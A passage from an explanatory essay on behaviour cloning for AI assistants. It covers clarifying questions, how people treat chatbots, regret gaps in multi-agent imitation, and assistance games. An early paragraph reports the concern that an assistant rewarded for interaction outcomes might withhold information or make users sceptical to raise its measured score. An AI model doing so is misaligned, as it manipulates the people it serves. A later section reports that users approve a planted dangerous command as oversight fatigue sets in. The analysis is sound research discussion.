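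Foster and colleagues call a bound based on total variation trivial. Their own guarantee took more work because it shrinks faster as the number of demonstrations grows. Both results assume that customers respond to a given message in the same way whether it comes from the copy or the agent. They also assume that the reward depends only on what the trajectory contains. Whether the customer writes again the next day can count towards the reward, provided that the chat determines how likely that is.

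A close copy can't earn much more or much less interaction reward than its demonstrator. If the agent never mentions backup codes, training won't push the copy to mention them, even if they would help many customers. A developer could multiply the reward for solved problems by ten and get exactly the same copy, because the training never uses the reward.

Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that a system rewarded for the results of a collaboration may influence people in ways they wouldn't endorse. For example, it might withhold information or make users sceptical because that improves the measured result. They consider this risk a reason to study interactive alignment more carefully, and they don't propose replacing existing methods with it. Behaviour cloning can be an advantage here because log loss gives a model no incentive to discover such tactics, although the model will still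 copy any that its demonstrator used.

### A request with two meanings

A small example shows how much likelihood and interaction reward can differ. A customer who has both an open order and a subscription writes "please cancel it". In 70% of cases the customer means the order, and in 30% the subscription. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for cancelling the right one and 0 for the wrong one. It can ask which one the customer means, but asking reduces the reward by 0.1 because it takes up the customer's time.

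Suppose that the company pays annotators to write both the customer's message and the reply. The annotators know what they meant, so they never ask a question, and they score 1.0. The copy sees only the message. If it samples its replies at the learned probabilities, it cancels the order 70% of the time and the subscription 30% of the time, whatever the customer meant. Its expected reward is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

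If the model always takes the likelier meaning, it earns 0.70. If it always asks, it earns 1 − 0.1, or 0.90. But the annotators never ask, so giving any probability to asking means giving less to the replies in the records. The table shows what happens when the model sometimes asks and otherwise samples as before.

| Chance of asking | Average log loss (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.611 | 0.58 |
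| 10% | 0.716 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.304 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 2.913 | 0.87 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.90 |

Asking more often raises a model's reward but also its log loss, so a developer who selects models by log loss will choose the one that never asks.

This doesn't contradict the limit of Rδ. The copy's messages have the same distribution as the annotators' messages, but the reward also depends on what the customer meant, which can't be determined from the message. If the trajectory includes the customer's meaning, the annotators' replies always match it, while the copy's replies fail to match it 42% of the time. The total variation distance is then 0.42, which equals the difference between 1.0 and 0.58. The cause is the same as in the chats where the agent could read a second screen, but here the copy could get the missing information by asking a question.

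Now suppose that the demonstrators don't know what the customer means. They ask half the time and otherwise cancel the order, which is the more likely meaning. They earn 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.80, and an exact copy also earns 0.80. The copy has all the information its demonstrators had, so it matches them, but it doesn't improve towards the 0.90 it could earn by always asking. Sampling at a low temperature would help only if the demonstrators asked more often than they cancelled. If they asked 60% of the time, the copy would always ask and earn 0.90, but at 40% it would never ask and would earn 0.70.

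The company could keep only the successful chats. Every chat with a question succeeds but only 70% of the guesses do, so the share of chats with a question rises from 50% to 59%, and a model that copies the remaining chats gets an average reward of 0.82. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a related way to build training data, in which a judge scores a model's conversations and those whose questions covered most of the missing points become positive examples. Selecting by outcome adds some information about consequences to the demonstrations, but somebody has to judge the outcomes. It can also favour the worse choice. If each question reduced the reward by 0.5, guessing would be better than asking, but keeping the successful chats would still increase the share of chats with a question. Selection doesn't help when annotators know the meaning, because all their chats succeed and none contains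 a question.

A better remedy in that case is to have the annotators reply as if they knew only what the message says. They would then ask every time. This would lower their score from 1.0 to 0.90 but raise the copy's from 0.58 to 0.90, so the highest-scoring demonstrator isn't always the best one to copy.

The company might also avoid the problem without changing the model, for example by letting the customer select what to cancel from a menu. A menu resolves this ambiguity, but the company can't provide one for every request a customer might phrase unclearly. Chen and colleagues argue that designing a workflow in which people and AI systems work well together is hard to separate from alignment, because a model's behaviour affects what people check and delegate.

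### Copying a demonstrator that asks well

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests copying on a task very like this one. A simulated shopper refers to an item, such as a jacket, and a 7-billion-parameter language model has to work out which one the shopper means. The model can ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position. Each question subtracts 0.1 from its reward, while naming the right item adds 1 and naming the wrong one subtracts 1. The demonstrator is a program that knows the right item but names it only after the shopper's answers have ruled out all the others, so it still asks the questions the model would need to ask.

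Before training, the model earned an average reward of 0.486 across 2,483 test cases, less than the 0.584 it earned when the researchers told it to answer at once. Without that instruction, it asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous cases. Many of its questions were offers to add an item to the shopper's basket. After supervised fine-tuning on the program's demonstrations, the model asked in every ambiguous case and in no others, and earned 0.938. The best of three reinforcement learning methods, all starting from this fine-tuned model, earned 0.940.

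These results show that copying can teach a model when to ask. The demonstrator was close to optimal for this reward, so a faithful copy was too. However, Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that the training treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad, since both depart from the demonstrator. In this task the penalty is 2 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an unnecessary question. If the penalty for questions increased, the copy's decisions also wouldn't change unless someone made new demonstrations to train it on.

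The number of demonstrations mattered most for the harder cases.

| Shopping episodes in the training data | Average reward | Accuracy when two or more questions were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.688 | 33% |
| 11,035 | 0.908 | 71% |
| 29,635 | 0.938 | 88% |

With 150 episodes, the model was already fairly good at deciding whether to ask a first question, partly because the task made that decision easy. The model saw a list of candidate items, which contained only one item when the request was unambiguous. Learning which questions to ask and when to stop took far more data. The largest dataset included 18,600 synthetic episodes that the researchers built to add more cases with several questions. The simulated shopper also gave exact answers every time, unlike real customers.

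### Clarifying questions in demonstration data

The demonstrations that developers use often contain few questions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. These instructions make sense for collecting good answers, but they remove many of the cases where a question would be the best reply and encourage the demonstrator to guess in the rest.

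In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for questions in UltraChat, a synthetic set of conversations for supervised fine-tuning. The assistant asked at least one question in only 11.8% of the conversations. This figure includes questions of every kind, such as offers of further help, so the share with a clarifying question must be lower.

Human conversations don't necessarily supply many more examples of clarification. Shaikh and colleagues' 2025 analysis of conversation logs included MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays an assistant and another plays a user. Those playing the assistant asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the language models in WildChat and Bing Chat. The analysis also reports that language models clarify a third as often as people, but the people in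 that comparison are the models' users, who did so in 6% of their turns.

The models may have asked for clarification too rarely, even though they asked as often as the human assistants. Users corrected the language models in 18% of their turns, while users in MultiWOZ corrected the human assistant in 3%. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The requests in these collections differ, so the figures are hard to compare directly, but they suggest that the language models' users had more misunderstandings to deal with, and that a good assistant in those conversations would have asked more often than the people in MultiWOZ did. A model trained to copy MultiWOZ's assistants faithfully would ask for clarification in about one turn in fifty, even if its users needed it to ask more often.

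### Separating demonstrations from preference training

Most assistants also go through preference training, which favours the replies that people or models preferred when comparing alternatives. If an assistant rarely asks questions, either supervised fine-tuning or preference training could be the cause. In 2023 experiments, Shaikh and colleagues separated the effects of the two stages. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on UltraChat, and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences. For the second stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

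The researchers tested the models on recorded conversations between people seeking emotional support and human supporters. At each of the supporter's turns, each model wrote its own message from the same history. GPT-4 then labelled which messages asked a follow-up question, to learn more, or a clarifying question, to resolve a doubt about something already said. Agreement in the table is Cohen's kappa, which is 100 if two writers always ask at the same points and 0 if they do so only as often as chance predicts. For human supporters, it measures agreement between people.

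| Author of the messages | Follow-up questions | Agreement on follow-ups | Clarifying questions | Agreement on clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 36 | 3.1% | 48 |
| Mistral after fine-tuning | 20.0% | 18 | 0.5% | 12 |
| Mistral after fine-tuning and DPO | 16.0% | 15 | 0.9% | 10 |

Longer fine-tuning on demonstrations had no detectable effect on agreement. Longer preference training lowered it for both kinds of question. The researchers found similar declines in another family of models, which had trained on real human feedback. The preference data may be part of the reason, since questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

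The experiment is evidence that preference training worsened the timing of questions, but it is weaker evidence about how often models ask. Clarifying questions were so rare after both stages that the difference between 0.5% and 0.9% could easily be chance. The experiment also leaves open whether demonstrations can teach a model to ask, because UltraChat contained few questions to copy. Adding instructions to ask more didn't fix the timing either. With such instructions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, well above the human rate, but its agreement with the human supporters remained poor.

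Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest why preference training might discourage questions. Annotators usually compare single replies, and a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question that hasn't yet led to anything. The researchers therefore based preferences on the final replies that questions led to. Simulated users, each with a particular meaning in mind, answered each clarifying question, and the model then gave each user a final reply. The preferred question led to the right reply for the most users. This count is a rough estimate of the action value described above.

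Three language models were trained on short factual questions, many of which had several correct answers depending on what the user meant. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the models' final answers matched the ones different users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying direct answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Copying clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
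| The same, then preferences over single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then preferences over later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Copying clarifying questions produced a clear gain for all three models. GPT-4 wrote these questions after seeing several possible answers, which showed that a request could mean different things but not which meaning a particular user intended. Training on preferences over single replies had mixed effects, while training on preferences over later outcomes helped every model. Some of the gain may come from hints in the simulated users' answers. The researchers removed answers that gave away the solution, but scores also rose on unambiguous questions, which should need no clarification.

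In these comparisons, the models trained on clarifying questions always asked one. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, using both kinds of demonstration. Models trained by copying alone asked in 12%, 40% and 43% of cases. After training on later outcomes, they asked in 56% to 61%, and their scores rose by 1 to 4 points. These rates were close to the share of test questions that were ambiguous, about 60%, but the Llama 2 model's decisions matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that asked at random equally often. The Llama 2 model was somewhat better at avoiding questions when its direct answer would have been right.

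Other attempts to teach questioning by demonstration have had less success. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) tests models on writing tasks with missing information. Fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.51 to 0.47 and a Qwen 2.5 model's from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's score to 0.65. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned models didn't learn to question users reliably in unfamiliar situations. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) uses fine-tuning only as a first stage, to teach a model to interrupt its reasoning with a question. The second stage trains the model with a simulated user and a reward, because the demonstrations don't directly teach whether a question is necessary.

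The difference from the shopping task is probably due to what the demonstrations covered. In the shopping task, the model was trained on thousands of episodes of the same kind as the test, and the input showed what was still uncertain. In an open-ended writing task, the model has to identify what the user has left out. A demonstration shows when someone asked a question, but many rules could explain why they asked it then, and only some of those rules work for the next user.

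### How often recent models ask

Many of these results come from models that are now old. The 2025 analysis by Shaikh and colleagues included RIFTS, a test of whether a model asks a question when a request needs one and refrains when it doesn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models tested chose correctly about 23% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right in 96% of the cases that needed no question and 2% of the cases that needed one.

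More recent models vary widely in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models simulated office tasks with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two models did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time they might already have acted on a wrong assumption. *AM-Bench* (2026) records cases in which agents asked for exactly what was missing. In one, a GPT model asked which company's transactions it should find and where to save the result. In another run, with the full instructions, it finished the task without asking.

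How often a model asks for clarification is a poor measure of whether it asks at the right times. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several training methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions, and found that models that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask. Data from real use have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

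Anthropic states that it trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous. Developers can train this behaviour with demonstrations, preferences or rewards for outcomes, so readers can't tell from a released model's behaviour how much copying contributed to it. Experiments that change one stage of training at a time are better evidence. In those experiments, models that copied demonstrations learned to ask well only when the demonstrator had asked well in situations like the ones the models later faced.

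## People who respond differently to the copy

Customers partly determine which situations an assistant faces, and they may treat a chatbot differently from a person. The guarantees for close copies assume that they treat both the same way. The probability of a whole chat is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's replies and the customer's messages, each given the history so far. Behaviour cloning fits only the assistant's replies, so if customers respond differently to the copy, its chats will differ from the demonstrator's even if its policy is identical to hers.

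Suppose the support agent and her copy both give a wrong instruction in 5% of cases, and customers catch 80% of the errors when they think a person made them but only 20% when they think a machine did.

| In 10,000 cases | Agent | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the customer catches | 400 | 100 |
| Cases that end badly | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |

The copy has the lowest possible log loss but four times as many bad outcomes as the agent. To match the agent's results, it would have to err in only 1.25% of cases, and it won't learn to do that by copying someone who errs in 5%. The difference in how people respond can also favour the copy. If customers distrusted machines and caught 90% of the copy's errors, only 0.5% of its cases would end badly.

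The difference in expected reward is still at most Rδ, but δ now includes the change in the customers' behaviour. Here δ is 0.03, and with a reward of 1 for every case that doesn't end badly, the difference is also 0.03.

### Value gap and regret gap

A change in people's behaviour can also lead to histories that the demonstrations don't contain. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for a mediator that advises several players, such as a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers. At every step, the mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player sees the others' recommendations. The players' actions together determine the next state and each player's reward. This continues for a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. The demonstrations come from an expert mediator, such as an earlier version of the app. The learner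 doesn't know the players' rewards.

Some drivers follow every recommendation. Others are strategic, and leave the recommended route when a different one suits them better. Let J(σ) be a player's expected total reward when everybody follows the mediator's policy σ. Let J(σ, φ) be the same player's expected reward when he alone deviates according to a rule φ, such as "take the motorway whenever the app recommends the ring road". With E for the expert's policy, the definitions are:

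- value gap = the largest J(E) − J(σ) for any player
- regret of σ = the largest J(σ, φ) − J(σ) for any player and any deviation
- regret gap = regret of σ − regret of E

If the value gap is zero, drivers who obey the copied app are at least as well off as they were with the expert. If the regret gap is zero, the greatest incentive any driver has to disobey is also no larger than it was with the expert.

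To compare the two gaps, Tang and colleagues split a player's gain from deviating into three terms:

J(σ, φ) − J(σ) = [J(σ, φ) − J(E, φ)] + [J(E, φ) − J(E)] + [J(E) − J(σ)].

The last bracket is the ordinary value gap, which copying can make small. The middle bracket is what the player would have gained by deviating from the expert's advice, which the learner cannot affect. The first bracket compares the copy with the expert after the player has deviated. To keep that difference small, the learner needs information about what the expert would have recommended in the states the deviation leads to.

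### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can match the expert in every state the expert visits and still have a regret gap that grows with the horizon. Their example is a two-player game in which both players always receive the same reward and each has three possible actions.

1. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both players. If they obey, they take a lower road that earns nothing.
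2. If player 1 takes action 2 instead, they come to a junction.
3. If player 1 then takes action 2 while player 2 takes action 1, they reach an upper road that earns 1 point at each of the remaining H − 2 steps.
4. At the junction, the expert would recommend action 3 to both players. As long as player 2 obeys, player 1 can't reach the upper road.

The copy gives the same recommendations as the expert at the start and along the lower road, but at the junction it recommends action 1 to both players. The table shows the total reward for a horizon of 100.

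| Mediator | Both players obey | Player 1 takes action 2 twice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 98 |

The value gap and the expert's regret are both zero, so the whole regret gap of 98 comes from the junction. The expert's players never reach the junction, so even unlimited demonstrations wouldn't show what the expert would recommend there.

The deviation in this game benefits both players. Regret measures how much a player can gain by ignoring the mediator, and that gain doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Regret still matters because a mediator's job is to coordinate people. Unlike the copy's recommendations, the expert's form a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to depart from them. In real traffic, a driver who gains by leaving the recommended route may slow everyone else down.

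### One assistant and one user

The theorem does not apply when there is only one player. Tang and colleagues prove that the two gaps are equal in that case. When nobody else affects the outcome, the best deviation is the best possible policy, and its reward J* is the same whether the copy or the expert gives the advice. The copy's regret is J* − J(σ) and the expert's is J* − J(E), so the regret gap is J(E) − J(σ), which is the value gap. If an assistant only advises and its user is free to ignore it, a copy with no value gap has no regret gap either.

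But many assistants also act. The copy of the support agent sends links, issues refunds and transfers customers, so it is effectively a second player. In the game above, suppose the customer is player 1, the assistant is player 2, and each step on the upper road subtracts a point instead of adding one. A customer who takes action 2 twice loses nothing with the human agent, who takes action 3 at the junction, but loses 98 points with the copy, which takes action 1.

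The customer doesn't have to be strategic for this to happen. He may behave differently just because he believes he is talking to a machine. The theory is therefore relevant here mainly for its comparison of the copy with the demonstrator after the partner's behaviour has changed. The regret gap is less relevant, because the company cares more about how chats turn out than about whether customers could gain by ignoring its assistant. The theorem also describes the worst case, and a pretrained language model may well respond sensibly to unfamiliar behaviour.

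A company that replaces the agent with a copy can lose reward in two ways. The agent might do worse if customers treated her like a machine, and the copy might do worse than she would with those same customers. The opening example involves only the first. For an example of both, suppose the agent fails to solve 10% of ordinary chats. When customers think they are talking to a machine, 15% of them type "human" over and over. The agent would fail with 20% of these customers, but the copy has no records of such behaviour and fails with 70%.

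| Bad outcomes | Agent, treated as a person | Agent, treated as a machine | Copy, treated as a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors nobody catches | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Unsolved chats, when some customers demand a human | 10% | 11.5% | 19% |

Better demonstrations can teach the copy to handle customers who demand a human, which would bring the 19% down to 11.5%. They can't reduce the 4% if the agent keeps working as she does now. But if she noticed that customers had stopped catching her errors, she might change how she works, for example by asking them to confirm each step, and a copy could learn that from her.

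### Covering deviations or asking the expert

Tang and colleagues give two conditions under which a learner can keep the regret gap small. One is that the demonstrations cover every state, including those that only a deviation would normally reach. Let β be the share of recorded steps spent in the rarest state, ε the copy's average error on the records, H the horizon, and u the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The regret gap of ordinary behaviour cloning is then at most about εuH/β, and Tang and colleagues show that it can be that large. With an error of 0.1%, u = 2, a horizon of 100 and β = 1%, the formula gives 20 points. In long interactions β can be extremely small, because the number of possible situations grows quickly.

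The MALICE algorithm removes the division by β, which lowers the figure to 0.2. It simulates each possible deviation and gives more weight to recorded states that the deviation would make common.

The other condition is that an expert can answer questions. The algorithm BLADES extends DAgger by running the copy under every possible deviation and asking the expert what she would recommend in the resulting states. It has the same limit of about εuH and doesn't need demonstrations that cover everything. Letting the copy practise without an expert isn't enough, because practice shows where deviations lead but not what the expert would do there.

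Checking every deviation is impractical. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions, a player has 3^30, or about 200 trillion, possible rules for responding to recommendations.

Freihaut and colleagues study games between two players with opposite interests. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the Nash gap is the sum of what each player could gain that way. Their upper limit on the Nash gap for behaviour cloning is proportional to a coefficient that measures how much more often a player's best response to the copy would visit a state than the demonstrations do. If the best response leads to a state with no demonstrations, the coefficient is infinite. They prove that for any method that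 uses only recordings, there are games of this kind in which the Nash gap never shrinks, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the rules. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that in general games, even zero imitation error doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

Querying the expert solves the problem without going through every deviation, but it takes many queries. One of Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms needs up to 16 times as many queries each time the target for the Nash gap is halved, and it relies on a separate program that can compute a player's best response. Another works without that program but needs up to 256 times as many queries for each halving. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) extends the theory to linear Markov games and describes the area as still relatively underexplored.

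A support company has an easier task because it needs to prepare only for how customers behave with a chatbot. It could use DAgger on chats between the copy and real customers. It could also have the agent answer customers under the chatbot's name. This would record how she deals with people who believe they are talking to a machine, but it would mislead the customers.

### How people write to chatbots

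How much this matters depends on how differently people behave. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. A separate language model rated the messages to human agents 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in clarity, emotional intensity or the amount of useful information.

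Zhang and Yu then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise what a customer wanted. They trained it on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on messages to chatbots. Adding terse and formal rewrites of the training messages improved accuracy by 2.9%. Training on the terse rewrites alone reduced accuracy by 2.6%, although they were meant to imitate the way people write to chatbots. The combined dataset was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole gain. The model only labelled single messages, so the effect on a long chat could be larger or smaller.

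Some aspects of people's style stay the same when they talk to an AI. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that in conversation, people adapted to ChatGPT's language about as much as they do to other people's, while ChatGPT adapted to its users' language far more than a person would.

### Whether people check a machine's work less

Some experiments on code review come close to testing an exact copy, because they show people the same code and change only what they are told about its origin. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as generated by a language model. The practitioners spent longer looking at the code with this label, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no change in how thoroughly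 they read it. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the practitioners found.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) did measure errors, in an experiment with 385 participants. Each participant decided whether to accept a proposed code change labelled as the work of a person or an AI system. More complex code led participants to accept more incorrect changes, but the label had no statistically supported effect. These experiments don't support a difference as large as 80% versus 20%, at least for professionals whose task is to look for faults. Customers who want to log in may behave differently.

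Labels can still affect what people think of the work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between two patches, both written by language models, then chose again after being told where the patches supposedly came from. The paper describes what it measured as a bias toward the idea of human authorship.

This kind of bias may depend on experience with AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated code whose author had supposedly used AI or worked without it. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the disclosure made no detectable difference to how they rated the code or its author. In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues discuss, reviewers who hadn't adopted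 AI rated authors who used it 0.46 standard deviations less competent, but reviewers who had adopted it rated them almost no lower. Both studies named a person as the author, so they are weaker evidence about work that a machine does alone.

### Checking less over time

People may also check less as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers whom Claude Code asked to approve its commands. At one point the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The study did not include commands written by a person for comparison, so people might get just as careless with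 a colleague who asked for approval that often.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. So how carefully people check depends on how an assistant presents its work, as well as on who they think did it.

Long-term use shows a similar trend. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. The data are observational, so the trend may partly reflect better models or the departure of users who trusted the agent less.

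### Trust with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran experiments on how trust changes over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the adviser was a language model that argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident about. The table shows how often participants gave up that answer.

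| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the correct answers | Participants didn't learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned to distrust the bad adviser. The adviser's record made no significant difference to people who received no feedback, and nearly half of those misled four times gave up a correct answer.

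A further experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants got feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of cases and with the human advisers in 65%. A good record also raised agreement with GPT-5 more than agreement with the human advisers. On the last question, participants agreed with GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For the human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

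The advisers' messages seem to have mattered more than whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI system, so the gap between GPT-5 and the human advisers doesn't show that people trust machines more. The experiment called both simply "an advisor", and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and contained much more mathematics. About half of the participants with a human adviser thought it was an AI system, and they were about as likely to agree with it as those who recognised a person. An exact copy of a human adviser would write the same messages as that person, so it might get much the same response.

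Even then, people could come to trust the copy differently. Chen and colleagues argue that AI systems lack the reputations, roles and accountability that help people make sense of a colleague's mistakes. A customer may also meet the same chatbot many times but each human agent only once, so the chatbot's record has more chance to affect how much he relies on it. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that he will learn from that record only where he finds out what was right. He discovers within a minute that a reset link doesn't work, but he may never find out that the chatbot was wrong to tell him he isn't owed a refund.

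## Copied assistants tested with human partners

Helping someone with a task takes different behaviour from doing the task. If the support company trained a model to copy screen recordings of thousands of customers who got back into their accounts by themselves, the model would learn to click "forgotten password", open the email and choose a new password. It would not learn to ask what someone else has already tried or to explain a step they don't understand, which the recordings of the support agent do show. The same training method can produce a useful or useless assistant, depending on whose actions the company recorded.

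*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about inferring rewards. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee. It should then help them get coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

### Complementarity and assistance games

Chen and colleagues give a formal condition for two parties being better off working together. With r(x, b, a; h) again as the reward for a turn in which the person does b and the AI system does a, and ∅ for doing nothing, the two are complementary if

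r(x, b, a; h) > max[r(x, b, ∅; h), r(x, ∅, a; h)],

so that their joint reward exceeds what either would earn alone. If a customer alone would solve his problem 30% of the time, and the agent could solve it 40% of the time without hearing from him, any joint success rate above 40% meets the condition. A rate of 45% and a rate of 90% both count, so complementarity is a low bar for an assistant. A very capable assistant might even fail it by solving every problem alone.

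Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the task of helping as a game, which researchers now call an assistance game:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a goal, θ, from a distribution that both players know. The person sees the goal and the assistant doesn't.
2. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, b, a; θ), where s is the state, and each sees what the other did.
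4. The state changes in response to their actions, and they choose again.

The assistant has to work out the goal from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks, when only the person knows which of two shapes it should be. The robot keeps a probability for each shape and updates it after each of the person's moves. How much a move reveals depends on the person's whole policy. The robot can identify the shape after one move if the person always starts with a block that only the intended shape contains, but it may learn nothing from a first block that both shapes share.

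People who know that an assistant is learning from them should therefore sometimes act differently from people who work alone, because expert work is not always the best demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot that can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

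An assistance game is a kind of task that developers can train an assistant for in several ways, including reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. Developers can also use behaviour cloning, provided that the demonstrator is an assistant who can't see the goal either.

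### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared copying with other methods in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. Both know the goal, so the game doesn't test working out what somebody wants. They also do the same job, so recordings of two people cooking together show how to help a partner. The researchers designed five kitchens and recruited pairs of people online to play in them.

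| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Recorded games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks get in each other's way | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a circular path | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round | 15 |

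For each kitchen, the researchers divided the games into two halves and trained a copy on each. One copy simulated the human in the tests. The other was tested as an agent and also served as the practice partner for another agent, trained by reinforcement learning. The copies sometimes walked into each other over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a copy move at random after three steps in the same place. When two copies played together, most scored about as well as average people in the first three kitchens but much worse in the last two.

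The researchers also trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with itself, and by a variant that uses a population of agents. These agents scored very well with partners like themselves. With the simulated human, the agent that had practised with a copy did better than the self-play agents, and the copy itself generally scored in between. All of them could have done better, since an agent that had practised with the same simulated human used in the test scored far above the copy.

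Self-play works well in competitive games because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the agent's plan. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agents learned to use only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, they stood waiting for soup from the top one.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with a copy scored significantly better than both kinds of self-play agent, although its lead was smaller than in simulation. In some kitchens, it also did significantly better with people than people did with each other. Nobody played with the copy itself, but Carroll and colleagues infer that the agent would have outscored it in those kitchens, since a copy typically can't outperform its demonstrators.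 This inference is plausible but indirect. The simulated tests can't confirm it, because their "human" was itself a copy, made in the same way as the copy being tested and from games in the same kitchens. Real players also adapt to an agent's habits, which the simulated human couldn't do.

### Overcooked since 2019

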